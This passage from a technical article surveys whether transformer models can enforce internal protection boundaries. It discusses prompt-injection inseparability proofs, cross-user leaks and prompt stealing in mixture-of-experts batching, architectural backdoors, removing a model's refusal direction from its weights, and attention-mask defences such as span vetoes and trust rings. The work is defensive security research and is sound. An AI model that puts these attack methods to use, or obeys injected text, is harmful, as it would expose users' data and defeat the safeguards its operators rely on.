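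The deletion also harmed ordinary text prediction. Wang measured the harm as a rise in loss, where a rise of one nat means the model gives the correct next token about 2.7 times less probability. The loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in the Pythia models. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a total loss of only 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models had lost most of their ability to predict anything. The Pythia results show that the two directions are essential, but not that they are specific to copying. The evidence of a special role is better for GPT-2 small, where deleting Wang's two directions removed 92.3% of copying and raised the loss by 1.6 nats. Deleting the two directions that varied most on ordinary text removed 87.4% of copying and raised the loss by 7.0 nats.

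### Channels and traffic

Wang states that the map shows which components could exchange information, not which ones do. Two heads may have closely aligned directions, but on a given input the earlier one may write nothing along them, or another module may cancel what it writes. A paper on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread explains that superposition, in which a network packs many features into few dimensions, makes this a serious problem. Some of these features overlap by accident, so large virtual weights can link components that never interact on real data.

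Wang found that, on natural text, the activity of strongly aligned neuron pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, ignoring sign, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that many of the connections are in use, although two neurons can also be active together because they respond to the same input. Wang tested the function of only one community and one pair of directions, both through copying, in models that are small and old by current standards.

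*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) found less coordination between layers in three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. The 64 directions each layer affects most overlapped with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive about as much as chance would predict. This doesn't contradict Wang's result, because the study treated each layer as a whole and compared only neighbouring layers. Such a comparison could miss strong links between particular heads, and the heads that Wang's stricter test linked were typically five layers apart.

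Fernando and Guitchounts also calculated how a small change at the start of the network affects the end. In Llama, a change in any of the 4,096 dimensions affected the final vector mostly through only about seven directions. In OLMo, the number of directions fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so the narrowing is learned. These figures describe small changes carried from the first layer to the last, and are weak evidence of how much information modules in the middle exchange.

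### A shared workspace

If each component read the output of only a few others, the residual stream would work like a set of private channels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports evidence that some of the stream's content is available much more widely. The paper borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many of them can read.

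They looked for directions that make a model disposed to mention a concept, now or later. For a given layer, they calculated how a small change in the stream changes the final layer's vectors, averaged this over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J, and multiplied the model's output matrix by J. The result contains one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They call the method the Jacobian lens because a matrix of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the stream at any layer.

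Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction in the stream, the model answered "Rugby". In another, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed "orange" although the word was not in the output.

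The method selects directions by their effect on output, so the link between the lens and the model's words is partly built in. For a better test, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the rest of the stream. They took vectors that represent whole concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. They then scaled the parts to equal strength and repeated the exchange experiment. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part. When they also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the outside part's rate fell to zero.

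Gurnee and colleagues also report that, in the model's weights, these directions connect to more components, both upstream and downstream, than other directions do. This is the part of the finding that most resembles a broadcast. The pattern seems to apply mainly in the middle layers, since the lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model and shows the next word in the last few layers.

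Most of the model's work takes place outside the J-space. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but the lens showed "past" only when they asked about the tense directly. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude still interacted normally when the researchers prevented it from using the J-space, but lost its higher-order abilities.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete, partly because it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. They also do not claim that a transformer reproduces the whole structure in the neuroscience theory. That theory includes specialised processors that are sealed off from one another, and the researchers found no obviously separable ones in the model.

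## Why does a shared residual stream offer no protection boundary?

The residual stream offers no protection boundary because nothing checks what a transformer's modules read from it or write to it. Sharing storage does not by itself rule out a boundary, since processes share a computer's memory chips and page tables still keep them apart.

| Requirement | Processes | Modules of a transformer |
|---|---|---|
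| Private memory | The page table maps only the process's own memory | Each module's results go into a vector that all later modules read |
| A check on every access | The processor compares each access with the flags | None; learned matrices set how strongly a module reads each direction |
| A checker the checked part cannot alter | Only the kernel edits the table | Attention and routing depend on what earlier modules wrote |
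| Permissions that can be listed and revoked | The kernel can remove one program's access to one file | Removing a direction affects every module that uses it |
| A specified interface | Numbered system calls with defined arguments | Any vector of the right length |

### Five requirements

Some of a module's numbers are private. Its weights stay fixed while the model runs, so no other module can change them. A feed-forward block's neuron values exist only during its own calculation. The keys and values that attention stores for reuse come closest to private memory, but heads often share even those. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32 heads in a layer of Qwen3-30B share four sets of them. But a module can affect the output only by adding to the stream, where every later module can read or cancel what it added.

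Attention weights are not an access check, though they look a little like one because they determine how much each token's vector contributes to a head's output. The head calculates them by matching queries with keys, not from a list of what it may read. The weights also never reach exactly zero. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, the second still gets a weight of about 0.00005. Ordinary code does enforce one absolute rule, that a token's vector cannot draw on later tokens, but this rule separates positions in the text, not modules.

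An earlier module can change a head's attention weights, because it writes to the vectors from which the head computes its queries and keys. An operating system would have the same problem if programs could edit one another's page tables.

Researchers can list the possible connections between modules, as Wang did, but the list is nearly useless as an access matrix. Almost every cell is filled, because a coupling of exactly zero would be a coincidence. Revoking a single connection is also hard. If an engineer edits a reader's matrix to ignore the direction one writer uses, the reader also loses part of other writers' output, because writers use overlapping directions in a network with many more features than dimensions.

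The residual stream's interface specifies only the length of the vector that modules read and write. A kernel can reject a system call with an unknown number, but any vector of the right length is a valid input to a module. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong et al., 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, whose components interact through defined interfaces and contracts. Engineers can therefore check one software component without studying the rest, which is largely impossible with neural networks.

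### Interference through normalisation

One module can disrupt another without writing to any coordinate the other reads. Suppose a token's vector is (0, 0, 2, 0), and a module reads only the third coordinate. Before the module reads it, the model divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries, so a nonzero write to any other coordinate shrinks the value the module reads.

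1. The average of the squares is (0 + 0 + 4 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1, so the module sees 2 ÷ 1 = 2.
2. Another module writes 4 to the first coordinate, and the vector becomes (4, 0, 2, 0).
3. The average of the squares is now (16 + 0 + 4 + 0) ÷ 4 = 5, and its square root is about 2.24. The module sees 2 ÷ 2.24 = 0.89.

If the first module contains a unit that fires only above 1, the second module has switched it off. Any write larger than about 3.5 to the first coordinate would do the same. This happens even though the two modules have a coupling of zero, and giving each module its own coordinates would not have prevented it. It is like Alice filling a shared disk, leaving Bob unable to save his file.

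The write has to be large to matter. If it is at right angles to the existing vector and a tenth as long, it weakens other components' readings by only 0.5%. But some neurons do write enough to use this effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", which have unusually large weights. In GPT-2 small, these neurons write almost entirely along about a dozen directions that the model's output matrix barely reads, so they should hardly affect the prediction.

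Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss twice, once letting the normalisation respond and once holding its scale constant. The two measurements were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some of those cases the effect nearly disappeared when the scale was constant. Entropy neurons lengthen the residual stream vector, so normalisation shrinks all the output scores and the model becomes less confident, usually without changing its top choice. The researchers found similar neurons in four other model families, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2.

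*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested the explanation on versions of GPT-2 without normalisation. In the original GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three strongest of these neurons reduced the spread of the model's predictions by more than 3%. In the version without normalisation, disabling them changed nothing. Removing the normalisation required fine-tuning, which might itself have weakened the neurons. However, a model fine-tuned with its normalisation intact still showed a smaller version of the effect, so the neurons very probably act through normalisation.

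### Flow through a third module

One module can also influence another through a third. Suppose module A writes only to the first coordinate and module B reads only the fourth. Module C, in a layer between them, reads the first coordinate and writes half its value to the fourth. If A writes 6, C writes 3 and B reads 3. If A writes nothing, B reads 0. B's input depends entirely on A, even though A never writes to the coordinate B reads.

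Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition, a chain from A through C is harmless if C passes on no information from A. In an operating system, C might be a small program that engineers have checked for such leaks, but in a neural network it is a learned module whose output mixes everything it reads.

There are too many possible routes to check individually in practice. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads followed by a feed-forward block. In each layer, information can pass through one of the heads or none, and then through the feed-forward block or around it, which gives 13 × 2 = 26 options. Ten full layers lie between the first layer's feed-forward block and a head in the last layer, so there are 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, routes between them. This does not count the different tokens each route can pass through. Many of these routes carry almost nothing on a given input,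 but a guarantee would have to cover all of them.

Trust labels like those in FIDES would not help much inside the network. Once a head has added anything from an untrusted token to a vector, the whole vector becomes untrusted, as does everything that later modules compute from it. The labels would be accurate, but nearly everything after the first few layers would be labeled untrusted.

### Why routing to experts is not an access check

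In a mixture of experts, the router sends each token to only a few experts, but it does not check permissions, and earlier modules it does not control can change which experts it selects. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, converts the scores to probabilities and keeps the highest few. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the model uses two experts per token. It uses the first two, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If an earlier module adds something to the vector that raises the third score to 1.5, the third expert replaces the second.

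Routing also decides only whether an expert runs, and does not limit what the expert reads or which later modules read its output.

Router training also works against a clean division of subjects among experts. Without a penalty for uneven use, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add one. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to examine what experts end up doing. This second network breaks a model's vectors into many features, each ideally with a single meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then had a language model describe each feature and grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters.

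An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in a late layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE-1B-7B. With 50 clusters, one broad subject such as medicine might cover several, so these figures probably overstate the variety somewhat, but they are still far from one subject per expert.

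Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts don't each match one subject. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so one expert can handle several with little interference. When a training batch covers few subjects, the penalty for uneven use of experts also makes the router spread tokens on the same subject over many experts. If an operator deleted an expert to remove one ability, the model would probably lose parts of several other abilities and keep much of the one it was meant to lose.

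Oncescu and colleagues provide further evidence that routing allocates work. They changed which experts handle each token to avoid loading experts from slow memory, which would be unsafe if routing enforced permissions. In Qwen3, each token normally uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, and 16 tokens processed together need about 82 different experts if the router spreads them evenly. Their method guarantees each token only its few highest-scoring experts, then fills its remaining places with experts already loaded for other tokens. This reduced the delay in the layers with experts by 39% in a 30-billion-parameter model and 15% in a 235-billion-parameter one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

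### When users shared an expert's capacity

When several users' requests share a batch in an ordinary transformer, their calculations never mix. The structure of the calculation therefore keeps users separate, but it does not separate modules. Some early mixture-of-experts designs broke the separation between users.

Some mixture-of-experts designs limited how many tokens each expert could process per batch. When an expert was full, further tokens skipped it or went to another expert, so one user's request could affect another's. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated this in a toy experiment with Mixtral, an open model. By choosing the other requests in the batch, they changed its answer to "1+1=" from 2 to 1. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default and was not vulnerable, so they added one for the experiment. Removing the limit eliminates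 the problem. Randomizing the order of requests or raising the limit makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee protection.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* that one user's text could also leak to another when each expert chooses its tokens from the whole batch. They tested a two-layer version of Mixtral and assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model and could control which requests shared a batch. They called the attack infeasible against real systems at the time. They mainly recommended keeping different users' data independent within a batch, which is consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism.

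Current models mostly avoid the problem. According to Oncescu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 all choose a token's experts from that token's scores alone. *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) also recommends routing by the input alone, but because balancing the load when the model is in use would override the router's choices and make predictions worse. However, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists dropping tokens over capacity among common production methods. The faster routing that Oncescu and colleagues propose also makes a token's extra experts, though not its guaranteed ones, depend on the rest of the batch again.

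Users can affect one another even without shared experts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the same prompt can get different answers even when the model always picks the most likely token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The number of requests in a batch changes the order of some additions, and the small differences can change the answer.

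Thinking Machines Lab points out that no information leaks between requests this way. Under a strict reading of noninterference this is still a failure, because other people's requests change what a user sees, although a user could learn at most roughly how busy the server is. The remedy is to write the calculations so that their order never depends on batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such routines to SGLang, software for running language models.

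Other leaks come from the way people prepare models for use. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built a tool that examines a model's graph of calculations and tries to prove that no user's input can affect another's output. They designed it to catch tampered models, but it also found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that leaked between users by accident. These models used dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers to save memory and sets the rounding scale from the data. If a whole batch shares one scale, a large number in one request changes the rounding in the others, much as a large write to the residual stream changes what other modules read.

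The tool can give a proof because a sound model keeps each user's numbers separate throughout the calculation. A similar analysis of two modules in the same network would only show that the earlier one can affect the later one.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The lack of internal boundaries matters most when a model reads text from a stranger, because that text passes through the same modules as the user's instructions. Two papers from 2026 argue that no amount of training can guarantee that the two stay separate.

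In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) assume that instructions and outside text arrive as one sequence of tokens, and that the system tells them apart using only the content and the model's own calculations. An attacker could then write anything that marks an instruction, including the markers that show where the user's turn begins. They conclude that some text has a nonzero probability of making the model treat data as an instruction. A processor, by contrast, checks page permissions to decide whether memory contains executable code, rather than guessing from the bytes.

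This theorem is weaker than it appears. A model that samples its next token from its predicted probabilities gives every token some probability above zero, so it could take a forbidden action even without an attacker. The practical risk depends on how likely an attacker can make that action, and the theorem sets no minimum. The proof is also only a sketch. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that training can reduce successful attacks and say that their point is about guarantees.

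Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, attempt a fuller proof. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. A model has it if two untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about refusing requests, calling tools and saving to memory. For example, a model lacks the property if it refuses a request in plain English but accepts the same request in an unusual encoding. They assume that:

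- trusted and untrusted text go through the same calculations;
- nothing in the architecture marks where text came from in a way that the text cannot forge and keeps the two kinds apart;
- the model's decisions about refusals and tools come from those shared calculations.

The proof then has three steps.

1. The model cannot always tell where text came from. If it sees trusted and untrusted text equally often, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the internal representations of the two kinds are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If TV is 0.9, even the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time.
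2. Untrusted text influences the decisions, because attention gives it some weight at the positions where the model produces its output.
3. Training covers only finitely many ways of wording or encoding a message, but there are infinitely many. Nothing in the architecture makes the model treat the remaining ones in the same way.

Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared calculation can guarantee the property, and therefore that prompt injection cannot be completely prevented in such models.

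The third step is the weakest. It shows that training does not prove the model will behave consistently on new wordings, but it does not follow that the model behaves inconsistently, as the proof concludes. A model whose weights made it refuse every tool call would be consistent for all wordings, although useless. Evidence of consistency also need not come from finite examples. The proof of the seL4 kernel covers infinitely many inputs because it analyses the code instead of testing it. Nobody can do this for a large language model's weights today, but that is a practical limit, not a consequence of the theorem.

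The first step also has a gap. The word "the" has the same starting vector whoever wrote it, and between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in a collection of system instructions also appeared in users' messages. But later layers also use a token's position and surroundings, which may reveal where it came from. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains in those layers. They measured the distance between the two kinds of text inside Llama 3.1 8B and found that it rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 by layer 31. This distance does not measure how much the two sets overlap, and the texts differed in subject and style as well as origin.

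Semantic-faithful control is also not quite the same as resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeys every injected instruction, however the attacker words it, satisfies the property. A model could also never act on a stranger's instructions and still be inconsistent about which of the user's own requests it refuses. So even a flawless proof that semantic-faithful control is impossible would not show that preventing injection is impossible.

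Pant and colleagues also tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused every harmful request. The injected text did change the length and phrasing of some answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the text reached the relevant calculations, but they acknowledge that these changes do not violate the property as they define it.

The two papers support the narrower conclusion that training a model and testing it on any number of examples cannot give the kind of assurance that a page table gives. According to both papers, a guarantee is still possible if a mechanism outside the model decides which tools may run, as in CaMeL and FIDES. Pant and colleagues also exempt networks that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that block attention between them with fixed rules.

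Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data overwrites part of a program's memory and the computer runs it as code. Programs and data share memory, just as instructions and data share a language model's context. Processor makers eventually added a page-table flag that marks memory as non-executable. The comparison is fair, but the flag did not end buffer overflow attacks, because attackers learned to reuse code already in memory. Pant and colleagues accept that containing these attacks took about three decades and several kinds of defence.

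### Modularity without enforcement

Neural networks can still have specialized parts, such as Wang's group of copying heads in GPT-2 small. Lee and colleagues tested modularity more formally by splitting classifiers, networks that sort inputs into fixed categories, into components. They counted a split as successful if the components were smaller than the original network, did not overlap too much, and together gave nearly the same answers as the original on inputs where it almost chose a different category. Transformers that classify text mostly passed this test, while image classifiers often failed.

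This result is useful for security because a component extracted as a separate network can run in its own process, with a real boundary around it. Lee and colleagues also found that smaller networks are easier to verify, which is consistent with Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small. But they tested whether the components could reproduce the original's behaviour when all of them work normally, not whether one could withstand another that misbehaves. They also studied classifiers, which do much less than a model that writes text and calls tools.

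A function can be well localised and still be unprotected. Pant and colleagues describe research showing that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its residual stream. Someone with the model's weights can remove this direction, after which the model refuses far less often but keeps most of its other abilities. The model also has no mechanism to restrict which modules write along that direction.

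Weak coupling between modules may still be enough to protect against accidents. In GPT-2 small, two unrelated directions typically overlap by about 0.036, so a module reading along one picks up 0.036 from a write of size 1 along the other. If 100 modules each make such a write with a random sign, the total disturbance is typically about 0.36, because many contributions cancel. If the contributions all have the same sign, it is 3.6. Random faults resemble the first case, while an attacker searches for inputs that produce the second. In Anderson's terms, weak coupling can contain errors but does not resist attacks.

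Operating systems do not separate processes perfectly either. Processes share caches and memory connections, which Spectre and Meltdown exploited. But these leaks occur through side channels, and the system still checks access to memory, the main route between processes. A transformer has no such check on the residual stream, the main route between its components. Closing a processor's side channels is difficult, but it improves a boundary that already exists.

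If developers only penalise connections between two groups of modules while training them together, the model can still learn weak or indirect connections across the partition whenever they improve its predictions.

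## Can a protection boundary be built inside a network?

Unlike a training penalty, a protection boundary has to make forbidden connections impossible while the network runs. The difficulty depends on what the boundary separates. Engineers must control what passes between token positions to keep a stranger's email from affecting the answer to a user's question, and what passes between modules to keep one attention head from affecting another. Engineers can already separate positions exactly, but researchers seem to have separated modules only in very small networks.

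### Blocking attention

Only attention moves information between token positions in a standard transformer, so restricting attention is enough to isolate positions from one another. All positions use the same modules, but this doesn't break the isolation because the weights don't change while the model runs. Two processes can likewise share one copy of a program's code, as long as each has its own data.

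An attention head turns scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the software replaces a score with minus infinity before this step, the weight is exactly zero. Language models already use this method to stop tokens from using information from later ones.

Subtracting a finite number from an attention score makes the weight small but not zero. Suppose a head can attend to one token from the user, with a score of 2, and one from a stranger's text. The table gives the weight on the stranger's token.

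| Score of the stranger's token | No rule | Score reduced by 10 | Score set to minus infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 0 |
| 12 | 99.995% | 50% | 0 |
| 16 | 99.9999% | 98.2% | 0 |

An attacker who writes the text can search for wording that raises its score. The model's weights limit how high the score can go, so a large enough penalty may be safe in practice, but someone would have to work out that limit for each model.

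### Hiding a span of text

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a "span veto", in which software marks a span of text and sets attention scores to minus infinity so that no token outside the span can attend to any token inside it, at any layer or in any head. Tokens inside the span can still attend to one another and to earlier text, because tokens outside cannot read what they compute.

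The guarantee is a form of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference. Replacing the span's content with any other text of the same length, in the same position, changes none of the numbers that the model computes outside the span. The proof goes layer by layer.

1. Before the first layer, the vectors outside the span depend only on the tokens outside it.
2. Suppose that, after some layer, no vector outside the span depends on the span's content. In the next layer, a token outside the span uses only its own vector and the vectors it attends to. The mask keeps all of these outside the span, so the result doesn't depend on the content either.
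3. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, including the last, which produces the answer.

No other token can relay the span's content, because it would first have to read the span. Modules in an ordinary network have no such guarantee, because a vast number of routes connect them and no single rule blocks every route.

The proof also requires calculations that give the same result whatever else is in the batch, so that rounding differences don't change the numbers.

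Russinovich ran four tests on each of ten models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters:

- After the software replaced the span's content with other text of the same length, every activation outside the span had to match the original to the last bit.
- The total attention from outside the span to tokens inside it had to be exactly zero.
- A document with no marked span had to give identical results with and without the veto.
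- The model had to answer questions about eight facts that appeared only inside marked spans. Without the veto, it recovered all eight. With the veto, it recovered none and answered "unknown".

All ten models passed the tests. The proof covers every possible text, which the tests cannot do, so the tests are meant to show that the software meets the proof's conditions.

The question test is the weakest of the four because it can fail to distinguish an enforced veto from a learned imitation. Russinovich trained models to imitate the veto, to study how someone could hide such behaviour in a model's weights, and the largest of them also recovered none of the eight facts. But replacing a span's content changed the imitations' output scores on all 40 documents. For the three models in this comparison, the typical change was 14 to 23 times smaller than in the unmodified model, while with the enforced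 veto it was exactly zero.

The imitations also failed on unfamiliar material. One trained on news articles still reproduced 61% of marked passages when the documents contained computer code. Russinovich advises never using a trained imitation to quarantine text.

### What the veto leaves open

The length of a span can reveal information about its content. If a hospital marks the diagnosis in a patient's record, "flu" takes fewer tokens than "adult-type fibrosarcoma", so the positions of all later tokens depend on the diagnosis. If a span can be 1 to 1,024 tokens long, its length can reveal up to 10 bits. Russinovich suggests padding spans to standard lengths. With four standard lengths, the length reveals at most 2 bits, and with only one it reveals nothing, though the model can still detect that a span exists.

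Some recent models also pass information between positions through a recurrent state, a running summary that the model updates at each token. Masking attention doesn't block this path, so Russinovich's software recalculates the state as if the span's tokens were absent. The largest model, a mixture of experts called gpt-oss-120B, gave bit-identical results only when the software ran the experts without routing.

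The veto also depends on the software around the model. If a provider caches a prompt's intermediate results while the span is visible, a later request that reuses them receives traces of the span even when it should be hidden from that request, so the provider needs separate caches for requests that are allowed to see different text. An attacker's text could also contain the marker that ends a span, so the software has to neutralise such markers or choose unpredictable ones. The trusted computing base therefore includes the parser, the cache and the numerical routines, but not the model's weights, because the proof works for any weights.

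The main drawback is that the model cannot use the hidden text. An assistant can't summarise an email that it can't read. For tasks like that, Russinovich points to designs such as CaMeL. If nobody needs the text, deleting it beforehand is simpler. The veto makes most sense when a document has to stay intact or when different requests may use different parts of it. For example, a law firm could run one assistant that ignores each client's papers while it works for another. Russinovich proposes uses like this but did not test them.

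### Masks based on trust

A more flexible mask would let some tokens attend to a text while protecting others from it. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) gives each token a trust level, from the system prompt at the top to web pages at the bottom. A signature made with a secret key prevents text from being assigned a higher level than its source has. The software then sets the attention scores between certain levels to minus infinity. Gupta proves, much as Russinovich does, that a less trusted token cannot affect the vector of a more trusted one.

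The theorem applies only if the mask stops more trusted tokens from reading less trusted ones. The paper's formula instead blocks attention when the reading token is the less trusted one. If the user's tokens have trust 80 and a web page's tokens have trust 20, the formula stops the page's tokens from reading the user's, which may help keep secrets, but it lets the user's tokens read the page's.

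Reversing the formula would not help much either. The system prompt and the user's request usually come before the web page, and tokens already cannot draw on later ones. An attacker needs to influence the tokens the model writes afterwards, which contain the answer and the tool calls. In Gupta's design, these tokens take on the lowest trust level of anything they draw on, so they may use the page, and the theorem does not protect them.

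Gupta reports that attacks never succeeded with the mask, while without a defence they succeeded 54% of the time on one collection of 100 prompts and 48% of the time on another of 246. When the mask used a finite penalty instead of minus infinity, 1.2% succeeded. That difference is expected, but it comes from only a few prompts. The results are weak evidence because Gupta alone designed and tested the system, and it is unclear which direction the tested code blocked.

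### Learned biases

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, let training set the penalty. They borrow the term "ring" from processors and assign each token to one of four: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted sources, and 3 for untrusted text. For a token i that reads a token j, the score becomes

score = q · k ÷ √d + B(ring of i, ring of j),

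where q is the query of token i, k is the key of token j, d is their length, and B is a table of 16 numbers that all heads in all layers share. Before the final stage of training, the entries for rings 1 and 2 reading ring 3 are large negative numbers and the rest are zero. The model also adds a learned vector for its ring to each token's starting vector.

On four sets of injection attacks, between 17% and 33% succeeded against the original Llama 3 8B, and at most 0.7% succeeded against the modified one. Up to 8.6% succeeded against the same model fine-tuned without the new components. When Zhang and colleagues set the bias table's entries to zero in the finished model, between 68% and 90% of attacks succeeded, so the model's resistance depends mostly on the bias.

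The bias only discourages the flow. Zhang and colleagues call it a physical-level separation, but their stated goal allows untrusted tokens some influence, as long as the model does not treat them as instructions. They also tested attacks that used full access to the model's weights. One succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original model and 1.4% against the modified one. Another's success rate fell from 48.4% to 1.6% in their table, although the text gives 0.9%. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the attacker's answer.

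Labelling is also harder in practice than in these tests. Zhang and colleagues' training examples and matching test set put the injected instruction in ring 3 and the rest of the document in ring 2. An application can record that an email came from a stranger, but it can't identify which sentence is an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if the application assigns the whole email to ring 3, the model will largely ignore the legitimate content too.

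*Heads of Security* (2026) takes a similar approach, with gates on attention and separate labels for trusted text, untrusted text and the formatting tokens that structure a conversation. The formatting tokens need their own label partly because attention heads usually give a lot of weight to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Like the biases, these gates are learned, so their resistance to attack has to be shown by testing rather than proof.

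### Giving every module its own address

Attention masks do not separate modules, because the modules still share each token's vector. A boundary between modules needs something like private memory inside the vector and a fixed list of which module reads what.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer with both. They did this so that people could read the trained network as a program, not for security. Their design differs from an ordinary transformer in four ways.

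1. The vector consists of named variables, each with its own block of k coordinates. A variable takes one of k values, and its block contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Suppose k is 4, and one variable holds a letter from a to d while another holds a position from 1 to 4. The letter c at position 2 is then (0, 0, 1, 0) followed by (0, 1, 0, 0).
2. A module reads through selectors. A selector has one entry for each variable, exactly one of which is 1, so it picks out one block and ignores the rest. A head has three selectors, for its query, its keys and its values.
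3. Each module writes to a new block of its own, which the model appends to the vector. In the example, the first head's output lengthens the vector from 8 numbers to 12. No module can overwrite or cancel another's output.
4. A head follows a table that pairs each query value with one key value. It copies the value from the nearest token that matches, instead of averaging over many.

Training normally makes small adjustments, which is impossible when a selector can only be 0 or 1. Friedman and colleagues therefore train probabilities for each choice and gradually sharpen them. At the end, they keep the most likely option for each choice and convert the network into an equivalent Python program.

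One example is a network that reads sequences such as "a1b2b2a" and has to output the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier, here 1. It has two layers with one head each, which work together like the induction heads in ordinary transformers, but the selectors show which variables each head uses. The first head uses the position variable for its query and keys and copies the previous token into a new variable. The second head uses the letter for its query and the first head's variable for its keys. The network got every held-out example right.

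The selectors amount to a mostly empty access matrix. An engineer can change one selector without affecting any other module's access. Writing to one variable also cannot shrink the values that another module reads from a different variable, as it can with ordinary normalisation. A module can still influence a head indirectly, if the head reads a variable that depends on that module's output. But the engineer can follow the selectors backwards to list every module that could affect a given variable, which is impractical in an ordinary transformer. The classifier that produces the final answer still reads every variable.

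The selectors limit how many variables a head can read, but training chooses which ones, based on what reduces errors. Developers could presumably forbid certain choices before training, although Friedman and colleagues did not try this.

### What the addresses cost

A separate block for every head makes the vector very wide. With L layers, H heads per layer and k values per variable, the width is

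(2 + L × H) × k,

where the 2 stands for the token and its position. Twelve layers of twelve heads with k = 64 need (2 + 144) × 64 = 9,344 dimensions. GPT-2 small has the same number of layers and heads and uses 768. At 64 dimensions per variable, its vector would have room for only 12 variables, enough for the two inputs and ten heads. The formula also leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which write variables of their own.

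The wider vector carries less information than GPT-2 small's. Each of its 146 variables has 64 possible values and so holds 6 bits, for a total of at most 876 bits. The 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's vector could hold up to 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Ordinary networks can also use superposition, which separate blocks rule out.

A feed-forward block in this design works as a lookup table that grows quickly with the number of variables it reads. If each variable can take k = 64 values, two variables need 4,096 rows and three need 262,144.

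In the original tests, the programs got more than 99% of individual outputs right on five of seven small tasks, such as sorting up to eight symbols. On longer inputs and larger vocabularies, they were less accurate than standard transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case. They did better at finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, where the best program scored 76.1 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, against 70.5 for a small standard transformer. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method for the failures, because they could write correct programs by hand for many of the tasks that training did not solve.

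Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, tested the method again in October 2026 and counted an answer as correct only if every part was right. For each task, they trained 48 network sizes five times each and reported the best baseline. They then changed the training for some tasks and searched for inputs that the programs still got wrong.

| Task | Parts correct, baseline | Whole answers correct, baseline | Whole answers correct after changes | Wrong answer found after changes? |
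|---|---|---|---|---|
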